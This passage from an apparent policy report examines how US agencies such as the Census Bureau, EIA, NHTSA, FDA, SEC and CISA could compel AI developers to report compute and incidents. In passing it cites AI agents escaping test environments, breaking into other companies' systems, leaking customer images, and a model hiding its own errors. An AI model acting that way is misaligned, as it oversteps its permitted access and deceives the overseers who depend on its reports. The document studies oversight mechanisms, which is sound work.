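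The records contain little about the frontier developers' main data centres, because a company that installs American-designed chips in Texas exports nothing and needs no licence. An American developer would appear in them only for its projects abroad. The bureau could use a Section 705 survey to ask chip sellers for their total sales, then subtract exports to estimate how much computing power stayed in the country. To learn which developer controls it, the bureau would still have to ask the cloud providers or the developers themselves.

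## Using Census Bureau and energy surveys

The Census Bureau, like the Bureau of Industry and Security, is part of the Commerce Department and could ask cloud providers and developers how much computing power they control. It sends compulsory questionnaires to hundreds of thousands of companies every year, and its main authority to do so does not expire. But these are statistical surveys, so the department's export-control officials could not use a developer's reported chip count to decide whom to question next.

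The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, can compel large electricity users to answer surveys, and it has more freedom than the Census Bureau to decide who sees the answers. Its attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 failed within weeks. In November 2026 it proposed a national survey of data centres.

### The Census Bureau's power to demand answers

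Title 13 of the US Code requires the Census Bureau to hold an economic census every five years, for years that end in 2 and 7. Companies that receive a questionnaire must complete it. Between censuses, the bureau can run surveys to keep the figures current.

The maximum fine is $500 for refusing to answer a mandatory questionnaire and $10,000 for a willfully false answer, according to FindLaw's *13 U.S.C. § 224*. General sentencing law probably raises the maximum for refusing to $10,000 for a company. Neither offence carries a prison term, and the Justice Department rarely prosecutes either one.

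The legal duty to respond seems to matter more than the fine. In a 2003 test, the Census Bureau told some households that its American Community Survey was voluntary, and the share who mailed back the form fell by about 20 percentage points. Companies may respond similarly, although a frontier developer's lawyers would know how small the penalty is.

For surveys between censuses, even that penalty applies only under conditions that the U.S. Code's *Offenses and Penalties* (2011) sets out:

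- the questions are of a type that the bureau uses in a full census;
- the department publishes a finding that essential government work requires the information, or that the public or business has significant use for it and cannot get it elsewhere;
- for a new survey, the bureau gives at least 30 days' public notice;
- the bureau runs the survey no more than once a year.

Because of the last condition, most of the bureau's monthly and quarterly surveys are voluntary. The main exception is the Quarterly Financial Report, which the bureau took over from the FTC. Congress made it mandatory under a separate section and kept the FTC's list of subjects almost intact, including companies' "conduct, practices, management". It would be a stretch to argue that those words cover AI testing, because the section authorises only financial statistics.

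Congress paired the Census Bureau's power to compel answers with a promise of confidentiality. Section 9 of Title 13 allows officials to use a company's answers only for statistical purposes, prohibits publishing anything that identifies the company, and allows only sworn employees to see its individual report. An employee who unlawfully discloses a report faces up to five years in prison, a much heavier penalty than any company faces for refusing to answer.

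### From industrial output to questions about AI

The Census Bureau traced its Current Industrial Reports back to surveys of cotton, fats and oils that began in 1904. The program grew to cover dozens of manufactured products, including computers and semiconductors. The bureau asked computer manufacturers how many units they had shipped and what those were worth. This was probably the closest the government has come to a regular count of computing hardware, but the bureau ended the program after the 2011 reports because of budget cuts.

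In 2024 the Census Bureau combined seven annual surveys into one, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey. It asks companies about revenue, employment, inventories and capital spending. A developer that spent $10 billion on servers would have to include that amount in its reported capital spending, but the bureau would not learn how many AI chips the developer had bought.

| Survey | Frequency | Approximate sample | Mandatory? | What it covers about AI |
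|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic census | Every five years | 4 million business locations | Yes | Revenue of the industries that sell computing services |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Yearly | 385,000 companies | Yes | Capital spending, without a count of chips |
| Annual Business Survey | Yearly | 300,000 companies; 850,000 in some years | Yes | Use of AI and other technologies |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | 1.2 million businesses, in rotating groups | No | Whether a business uses AI or expects to |

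The two surveys that ask directly about AI measure its use by businesses, not its development. In the Annual Business Survey covering 2017, fewer than 6% of companies used AI, but those that did tended to be large and together employed about 18% of workers. The fortnightly survey put the share of companies using AI at 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% two years later. The bureau then broadened the question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the share rose to around 17% by the end of 2025. Much of that last increase came from the new wording. The bureau submitted the fortnightly survey for another White House review in September 2026, according to Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that distributes the bureau's statistics.

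None of these figures shows how a developer tests its models or what its agents have done. But the Census Bureau already requires businesses to answer questions about technology in its Annual Business Survey, and it could use that survey to count incidents among businesses that use AI. It could ask, for example, whether an AI agent had altered or entered a system without instruction during the year. With 300,000 companies in the sample, it could publish the results by industry without identifying any respondent. Small businesses would miss many incidents, and some would report ordinary software faults, so the bureau would need to test the wording first. Census State Data Centers noted that the bureau opened a 60-day comment period on changes to the survey on 22 October, so other agencies have until about 21 December to suggest such a question.

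### What a survey of computing capacity would take

The bureau could start a new annual survey of computing capacity without an act of Congress, because the companies that rent out computing power are already part of the economic census. It would first have to publish the finding of need and the 30-day notice. It would also need paperwork clearance, which takes months, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

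The finding of need should be easy to write because nobody outside the companies has a complete count of AI chips, and even the government's main estimate of data centres' electricity use comes from a model. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses equipment shipments and the power each device draws to estimate that data centres could use 11.8% of the country's electricity by 2030, within a range from 9.5% to 15.3%.

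A company that wanted to resist would probably argue that the bureau cannot penalize it for leaving the question blank, because the bureau has never asked for a count of AI chips in a full census. The bureau could reply that it has long asked about equipment and computing services, and that a count of chips is the same type of question. It could also remove the doubt by putting the question in the next economic census, which covers 2027 and will reach companies in early 2028. The law allows later surveys to repeat, under penalty, any type of question from such a census. Waiting for the census would delay the first annual survey with a secure legal basis until about 2029.

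The bureau would have to choose which companies to survey as carefully as it words the questions. It normally sorts businesses by industry, but the owners of large AI clusters belong to more than one. A survey sent only to firms that rent out computing would miss a social media company or a model developer that built a cluster for itself. The bureau would therefore also have to draw its list from chip sales, construction permits or electricity connections. It may use other agencies' records to do this, including those of regulators, but it cannot give regulators its survey answers in return.

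An agency with a stronger interest in compute than the Census Bureau has could pay for a survey of it. Title 13 lets the bureau run surveys for other departments at their expense and give them the resulting totals. The National Science Foundation's statistical centre, for example, co-sponsors the Annual Business Survey.

### St. Regis and the company's own copy

In the late 1950s the FTC was investigating whether St. Regis, a large paper manufacturer, had broken the antitrust laws by buying other companies, and ordered it to file special reports. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the company supplied only part of what the FTC wanted and refused to hand over its own copies of reports it had filed with the Census Bureau. The government sued to compel an answer and to collect $100 for each day of default.

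St. Regis pointed out that the bureau had promised confidentiality on the forms. The Supreme Court ruled for the government, six to three, in December 1961. The majority held that the census law limited the officials who received the reports but did not stop another agency from ordering a company to produce its own copy.

After the decision, the FTC still could not ask the Census Bureau for a company's report, but it could get the same document by writing to the company. In his dissent, Justice Hugo Black argued that the government was breaking its word and that it should "turn square corners in dealing with the people", just as it expects people to do in dealing with it.

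Congress agreed with Black within a year, amending Section 9 in October 1962 so that no other agency can demand a company's retained copy for any reason. The copy is immune from legal process, and nobody can use it as evidence without the company's consent.

The amendment protects the document but not the facts in it, as the companies in the Line of Business litigation later found. An FTC lawyer who wants to know how many chips a developer owned in December should therefore order the developer to produce its purchase records, not its census form.

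St. Regis was one of several challenges to the secrecy of business data. Anderson and Seltzer (2005) found that standard histories of federal statistics mention the case but omit other important episodes. Congress has also suspended the promise of confidentiality. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the commerce secretary give census records to other agencies for use in the war, and the bureau released information about identifiable people. A developer that treats Section 9 as a permanent guarantee is taking some risk, especially if Congress comes to see AI as a national emergency.

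### Reading computing power from electricity use

Electricity use shows how large an AI site is, because chips need power and large sites are hard to hide from the utility. If a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including servers, networking and cooling, a 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days, using roughly 100 gigawatt-hours. The Commerce Department proposed 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold in 2024.

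This calculation gives only an upper limit on training. The same chips may spend most of the year answering customers' questions, and newer chips do more work with each kilowatt-hour. Meter readings also do not identify the tenant, so an official would still need rental records to connect a site to a developer. But officials would have reason to ask for an explanation if a company reported very little training at a site drawing hundreds of megawatts.

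EIA's power to survey companies comes from the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. In a March 2026 letter, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged the agency to make data centres report each year. They cited the part of the act that covers facilities engaged in "major energy consumption", which clearly includes data centres. In 2024, a company that did not answer a mandatory EIA survey risked a civil penalty of more than $10,000 a day, roughly fifteen times the FTC's daily fine.

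### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

In January 2024 EIA asked the White House for emergency approval to survey cryptocurrency miners, who run large numbers of specialised computers to earn digital coins. The price of bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which gave miners a reason to use more power, and a cold snap had strained electricity grids. EIA estimated that mining accounted for between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity use, a wide range that supported the case for a survey.

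The White House approved the survey on 26 January, the same day that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent its survey to AI developers. The approval let EIA begin without the usual public comment. EIA ordered 82 companies to report every month until July. The form covered the location of each mine, its electricity use and supplier, and the number, age and computing speed of its machines. In effect, the government was requiring a young industry to register its computing hardware. EIA estimated that each report would take half an hour, but the miners said it took many times as long.

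The trade association Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Waco on 22 February. They argued that a rise in the price of bitcoin was not an emergency and that EIA had skipped the comment period they were entitled to. They also objected to giving the government commercially sensitive details.

Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day. He thought the miners were likely to win their challenge to the emergency approval. He also accepted that they would suffer harm that later damages could not repair. They could not recover the cost of answering from the government, faced penalties if they refused, and risked the disclosure of private business information. His order barred EIA from requiring the plaintiffs and their members to answer and from sharing what it had already received.

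The two sides reached a settlement on 1 March, five weeks after the White House approved the survey. EIA agreed to end the emergency survey and destroy every answer it had received. If it still wanted the information, it would have to begin again with a notice and 60 days for comment. The government also paid about $2,200 towards the plaintiffs' litigation costs. EIA does not appear to have run the mandatory survey since.

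EIA lost because it skipped the usual procedure. The judge did not rule that miners could keep their electricity use secret, or that the 1974 act excluded them. Even so, the government lost all the data, including answers from companies that had not sued. An official who wanted chip counts from AI developers quickly would face a similar group of respondents, who would probably have better lawyers.

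### Data centres in 2026

EIA moved more cautiously with data centres. On 25 March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, cooling, servers and site characteristics.

EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, explained the plan in an April letter to Warren. The pilots had to be voluntary because the agency had used a general clearance for small trials. The agency would run a second round in at least three more states, finish by 30 September, and then develop a mandatory national survey through the normal process.

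*Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reported that fewer than a third of companies had answered a state agency's questions. The state also had no complete list of operators, according to *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* (Martin, 2026). A federal agency can require companies to answer, but it still has to know which companies to survey and how to reach them.

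On 27 November EIA published its proposal for the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872. Every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment would report once a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt would power only about 700 of the chips in the example above, so the survey would cover data centres far smaller than those used for frontier training. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend about 8.7 hours each, at a total cost of roughly $1.2 million. A group of buildings that shares power and cooling would count as a reporting site, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

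Voltgrid News points out that the notice does not state whether companies would have to answer, even though Abbey had promised senators a mandatory survey. The notice also omits the questions. Comments close on 26 January 2027. EIA would then have to publish a second notice, as it did in May 2026 for its annual survey of manufacturers' energy use, and obtain White House approval. EIA plans to collect figures for 2026 during 2027.

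Other reports may reach the government sooner and with names attached. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December, directs EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an annual report that electric utilities file. EIA normally publishes the results utility by utility, so an outsider might be able to identify a data centre that is a small utility's only large computing customer. 商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission, approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that draw at least 50 megawatts, the size of the training site in the example above.

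### Secrecy against usefulness

Unlike the Census Bureau, EIA can choose whether to limit a survey's answers to statistical uses. Many of its forms include a warning that EIA may give companies' answers to other federal agencies, which can use them for regulation or law enforcement. For the new survey, however, EIA has promised protection under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which limits the answers to statistical uses, much as Title 13 does, and makes wrongful disclosure a felony.

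The promise of confidentiality will probably improve the answers. Data centre operators have reason to keep business details from their rivals, and in Texas cryptocurrency miners persuaded a judge that disclosure of such details was a real danger. An AI developer under FTC investigation has even more reason to be careful. If it believed that investigators would read its survey answers, it would have its lawyers write guarded ones.

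The confidentiality of survey responses seriously limits their use to a safety regulator. If one developer reported a tenfold increase in computing power, or one site reported far more electricity use than its stated work required, the statisticians would see this but could not tell anyone who might investigate. *Information is Power* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress should require data centres to make standardised and detailed disclosures. It notes that estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. Anonymous totals would help to settle that dispute, since researchers mainly need good averages, but they would do little for an official who needs to know which company to contact.

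Totals are also difficult to publish when there are few companies. Suppose six developers reported their AI chips, in thousands, as 900, 700, 40, 30, 20 and 10, for a total of 1,700. The second company could subtract its own 700 and conclude that the largest had no more than 1,000, which is about 11% above the true figure. Statistical agencies routinely test for this kind of subtraction before they publish, and a cautious agency would withhold the total. It might then have to withhold other figures that would let a reader work out the total.

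This problem matters less for EIA's 1,400 data centres as a whole, but it would return in a table of the largest AI sites in one state. There are so few frontier developers that almost any table about them alone would fail the test. The 2018 act lets an agency release identifiable answers with a company's informed consent, so officials could ask the developers to approve a combined figure. A company might agree to a total that supported its case for more power lines but refuse one that counted escapes from its test environments.

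## Requiring incident reports through safety regulators

Surveys collect answers on a schedule, so the government may not learn of an accident until the next round. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued a standing order that requires companies to report, within days, each serious crash involving a vehicle that partly or wholly drives itself. NHTSA did this without a new law from Congress, and the order has now been in force for more than five years.

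### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA relied on the 1966 National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which lets the agency "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports" or answer specific questions. Because the act does not limit the type of report, NHTSA has a stronger legal basis for requiring reports than the FTC, whose statute covers only "annual or special" reports.

NHTSA already received quarterly reports from carmakers, but they were of little use for this purpose. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), a carmaker had to report a death only if somebody was already alleging a defect, and the reports did not identify cars with automated systems. NHTSA asked the White House for emergency paperwork clearance for the new order on 29 June 2021 and got it the next day (NHTSA, 2021). The first report of a driver-assistance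 crash arrived on 20 July.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) treats a driving system, even a prototype, as "motor vehicle equipment," so a company that only writes the software still counts as a manufacturer. Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order must report crashes. In May 2026 there were 106, including Ford, the parts supplier Bosch, and the chipmakers Qualcomm and Nvidia. Nvidia also made a voluntary commitment on AI safety when it signed the White House accord in September.

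A crash is reportable if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States and the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The reporting deadline depends on the outcome of the crash and the type of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must pay attention.

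| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle is towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
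| Important new information about a crash in the first two rows | 15th of the next month | 15th of the next month |

The order's definition of a "crash" would be worth copying for AI. It covers any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency kept this definition broad and objective to limit the judgment calls that companies have to make. An AI order that covered only "significant" actions by an agent would require developers to judge which actions were significant.

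The other definition is "notice", which starts the reporting period. A company has notice when it receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach within five days of hearing about it from Hugging Face, even if its engineers still doubted the account.

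NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June, mainly to reduce the work for companies. Previously, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report within ten. They complained that they had to keep staff available every weekend and holiday, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and no longer requires reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the worst result was a towed vehicle. It estimates that the order now takes companies about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,300.

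One of the cuts removed a statement that NHTSA could have used against companies that fail to look for crashes. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, and a company that reports nothing may have had no crashes or may not have looked for them.

In April 2025, the maximum penalty for failing to answer NHTSA was $27,874 per violation per day, about forty times the FTC's daily fine that year for not complying with a special report order. Penalties for a related series of violations were capped at roughly $139 million. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to obtain the missing answers.

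Espeland (2026), an NHTSA presentation, counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a highly automated system was engaged. The agency now expects about 5,400 reports of such crashes a year, probably because robotaxi fleets have grown. Driver-assistance crashes and updates bring the expected total to 9,574 reports a year. Each report takes a company about two hours and costs roughly $250 in staff time, so the industry spends around $2.4 million a year. Most reports take an NHTSA analyst about 15 minutes to screen.

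The current order expires in April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, and in May 2026 it asked the White House to renew the paperwork clearance for three years.

### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

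Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but because of technical difficulties the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report. The form required a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise also left it out of the ten-day report and first described it in an update on 3 November.

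Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Two months later, it admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence an investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate and report on its compliance each year.

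Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, but prosecutors still treated the omission in the written report as a crime. An AI developer would therefore be unwise to file a misleading incident report and rely on the agency also having the transcripts. Cruise settled, so no court ruled on the prosecutors' theory.

The consent order also gave NHTSA information that it does not collect from other companies. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove in each zip code, important software updates, and its cars' known traffic violations. It also had to disclose the safety measurements it used, with the thresholds at which it would expand or cut back its operations. Frontier developers set similar thresholds in their safety frameworks, and a settlement like this one could require a developer to report how close each model came to crossing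 them.

The $2 million in federal penalties was trivial for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. California did far more damage when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. No agency could threaten a frontier developer in the same way, because training an AI model in the United States does not require a permit.

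### What the crash reports leave out

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data. A fleet with fifty crashes in a million miles would look the same in NHTSA's files as one with fifty in ten million. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that the agency could not check Tesla's claims that its Full Self-Driving software was up to ten times safer than a human driver. They asked NHTSA to require mileage figures (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

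NHTSA had already rejected that idea in May. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects and that the agency could request mileage in a follow-up investigation. That is a fair answer for an agency looking for one faulty design, but reports without mileage don't show whether the technology is getting safer. A standing order on AI agents would have the same gap unless it also required companies to report how many tasks the agents had run.

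Uneven detection is harder to fix. Robotaxis usually record a crash in detail, whereas many driver-assistance systems record little, and the manufacturer may not know about a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good monitoring may therefore report more crashes than one with poor monitoring. The order does not require companies to seek further details, so they have little reason to improve their monitoring.

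Even a company with good monitoring can report crashes late. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA said it was auditing the company because many of its reports described crashes from several months earlier or more. The senators pointed out that a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have notified Tesla.

The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The senators wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly withheld such details. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the crashes from the filings and questioned how much outsiders could learn from redacted records. NHTSA's chief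 counsel can reject a confidentiality claim, so the agency could release more without changing the order.

Companies do not have to report dangerous behavior that involves no impact, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance without touching it. In May, NHTSA refused to require reports of near-misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies. In July, the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

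The Cruise investigation gives some idea of how much that choice leaves out. When NHTSA closed the case, it noted that Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. NHTSA's concern about the burden is reasonable, because at two hours each those reports would have taken more than 2,200 hours. A monthly count of conflicts by type would have taken far less time and still shown whether the number was rising.

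NHTSA also declined to require independent verification of companies' reports. It compares them with police records, news stories and drivers' complaints, which are a useful check because crashes happen in public. An AI agent's escape from a test environment may leave no trace outside the company's own logs, so an AI regulator that copied this order would need another check, such as the power to inspect a sample of transcripts.

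### Medical devices that use AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires incident reports on a wider range of AI products than NHTSA does. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, most of which help doctors read scans. The manufacturer of any medical device must report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning about it, or within five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must also report such deaths.

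Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. For example, if a program failed to flag a bleed on a brain scan but a radiologist noticed it in time, the manufacturer might have to report the failure. NHTSA has refused to require near-miss reports.

In practice, the reports the FDA receives often don't show whether AI contributed to a problem. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 cases (25%), and that another 148 reports (34%) did not contain enough information to tell.

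In a broader count published in the same journal in 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. That total is about a tenth of what NHTSA expects to receive in a single year. Some of the difference is natural, since a crash is obvious and a missed tumour may not come to light for years. But they also argue that the FDA designed its reporting system around devices that break. A diagnostic model can instead become less accurate as the patients or the scanners change, with no specific event to report.

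The FDA's authority depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A program sold to detect cancer is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually is not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because its developer does not market it for diagnosis. If a chatbot gave somebody dangerous medical advice, its developer would probably not have to tell the FDA.

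### Banks, public companies and critical infrastructure

Three other reporting systems cover companies that use AI, and in some cases the developers themselves. All three have their own trigger and deadline.

| Who reports | What triggers a report | Time limit | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | A computer incident that seriously disrupts banking, or is likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that it happened | The bank's federal regulator, in confidence |
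| Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Everybody |
| Critical infrastructure operators | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom (rules still unsettled in late September 2026) | CISA, in confidence |

Bank regulators can learn the most because they do not have to wait for an incident. Their examiners visit regularly and can ask for almost any of a bank's records without suspecting a violation. They could demand a list of the AI models a bank uses, its tests of each one, and the log of an AI agent that paid the wrong account. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets them examine outside firms that do bookkeeping and similar work for banks. A developer whose agents post a bank's transactions might fall under the act, but examiners could look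 only at the service the bank was buying. Their findings are confidential, so the lessons of an incident may not reach other industries.

Securities law is unusual because it covers the developer as a whole, including its unreleased models. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and a company that sells shares to the public must describe the important risks to its business. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in that filing without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also review the draft and send written questions, which the company must answer satisfactorily before it can sell the shares. The staff could ask how many control incidents the company knew about when it described its risks. The SEC later publishes these exchanges, so the public might learn more from them than from the FTC's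 demands.

The SEC's incident rule for public companies is less useful. It covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. The theft of a model's weights would probably trigger a report. An agent that leaked customers' images, as OpenAI's agents did, might also trigger one if the leak was serious enough to matter to investors. An agent that broke into another company's systems would not trigger this rule, although the incident could become material for other reasons, such as a lawsuit. The company decides whether an incident is material, and a very large developer could easily judge an escape immaterial if it caused no financial loss.

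The cyber incident rule for critical infrastructure has a similar limit, because the duty to report falls mainly on the victim of an attack. The version CISA proposed in 2024 would cover an estimated 316,000 organisations, including companies that knowingly sell information technology to the federal government. A frontier developer with federal customers would probably be covered, and would then have to report the theft of its model weights. A company attacked by a developer's AI agent might file a report without knowing whose agent was responsible.

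CISA can subpoena an organisation that it believes has failed to report an incident, for example after seeing a news story about it. But the government may not regulate a company on the basis of its incident report alone. Congress included this protection to encourage candour. An AI developer's report about stolen weights could therefore help other companies defend themselves without leading directly to a penalty.

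### Where these powers stop

Except for securities law, each of these duties exists because an agency already regulates a product or industry that happens to include AI. This also limits the agency's authority over testing. NHTSA's order covers prototypes, but only on publicly accessible roads, so companies don't have to report crashes in a simulator or on a private track. The FDA requires companies to report unexpected harm when they test an unfinished device on patients, but not failures when they test its software on old scans.

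The distinction makes sense for cars, because a crash on a private track does not endanger the public, but it works badly for AI agents. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, for example, began in test environments that were supposed to be closed, much like a test car leaving its track. But no agency has authority over internet safety comparable to NHTSA's authority over road safety, so nobody could order the developer to report the break-ins on that basis.

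Suppose a developer discovers that a new model sometimes hides its own errors. A carmaker that has already installed the model to steer its cars must tell NHTSA once it concludes that the behavior is a safety defect, even if no car has crashed. A hospital supplier that has built the model into a scanner may have to report a malfunction to the FDA. A bank that uses the model has to answer its examiners' questions. If the developer has not yet sold the model to anyone, nobody has to tell these agencies about the behavior.

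A regulator can, however, use its authority over a product to get information from the developer of the AI model inside it. NHTSA may demand answers from "any person", so if a carmaker used a frontier model to drive, the agency could order the developer to hand over its test results and incident records for that model. The agency would have to show that its questions served vehicle safety. A question about how the model handled a hidden pedestrian in simulation would easily qualify, but the agency would need to explain more carefully why it was asking whether an earlier version had broken into a website.

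## Clearing the order and protecting the answers

NHTSA claimed an emergency and got White House clearance for its crash-reporting order in a day, a process that usually takes months. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress rewrote in 1995, requires clearance before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons within 12 months, even if answering is voluntary. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) decides whether to grant it. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and also reviews most federal regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025).

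The ordinary procedure has four steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and takes comments for 60 days.
2. It revises the questions, sends them to OIRA and publishes a second notice, which opens at least 30 more days of comment.
3. OIRA approves or rejects the questions, or orders changes, within 60 days. If it does not reply, the agency may go ahead for up to a year.
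4. OIRA issues a control number, valid for up to three years. The agency prints it on the form, along with a statement that nobody has to answer a form without one.

An agency that published its first notice on 4 January 2027 could take comments until 5 March, submit its questions ten days later and wait until 14 May for a decision. If companies then had 30 days to reply, the first answers would arrive in mid-June. The process can take longer. The FTC announced a study of its past merger settlements in January 2015 and was still taking the second round of comments that July.

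A company may ignore a request that lacks the control number or the statement. Under the implementing regulation, the eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public*, this is a complete defense that the company can raise at any stage. The regulation counts court orders as penalties along with fines, so the agency could not get a judge to compel an answer. The defense fails if Congress imposed the duty directly, as it did with tax returns. But the Office of Management and Budget's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) explains that the defense still applies when a statute only authorises an agency to impose the duty. Section 6(b) and Section 705 are statutes of this kind.

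Unless an agency can show a substantial need, OIRA also will not approve an order that requires reports more often than quarterly, sets deadlines shorter than 30 days, or requires companies to keep most records for more than three years. An order to report control incidents within 72 hours would need that justification. NHTSA has met this standard for an order that requires some reports within five days.

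Changing a cleared form takes time too. In October 2020 the FTC sought clearance for compulsory requests to ten or more tobacco companies about their sales and marketing. By May 2021 it wanted to add questions about devices that heat tobacco without burning it, and it had to ask for public comment again, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2021). Questions about AI agents would probably go out of date faster than questions about cigarettes.

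### Nine companies or fewer

The FTC usually avoids all this by sending its special report orders to nine companies or fewer, as it did when it studied social media, chatbots and personalized pricing.

The count includes separately incorporated affiliates if the recipient can reasonably be expected to pass the questions on to them. This is probably why the chatbot orders told companies not to seek information from such subsidiaries. Otherwise, Alphabet alone might have counted as several respondents. Orders sent at different times are also counted together, so sending identical questions to five developers in January and five cloud providers in June would make ten respondents. The FTC could avoid this by sending the two groups different questionnaires, as long as the differences were real.

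Requests to frontier developers are a harder case because the regulation presumes that a request involves ten or more persons if it goes to "all or a substantial majority of an industry". Five developers signed the White House accord, and a company could argue that those five are most of the frontier industry. *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, which OIRA maintains, warns agencies that they "may need PRA clearance" in this situation.

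The FTC could reply that the industry is AI development, which includes hundreds of companies. That would be less convincing if the commissioners' resolution authorised a study of "frontier developers". A better reply is that the regulation *deems* a general rule to involve ten persons but only *presumes* it for an industry-wide request, and a presumption can be rebutted. The FTC could show that it sent five orders, that the recipients would not pass the questions on, and that nobody else would receive them that year. A developer would object that the presumption never has any effect if counting the recipients is enough to rebut it. But it might still matter when, for instance, an agency writes to a whole industry without knowing how many firms are in it.

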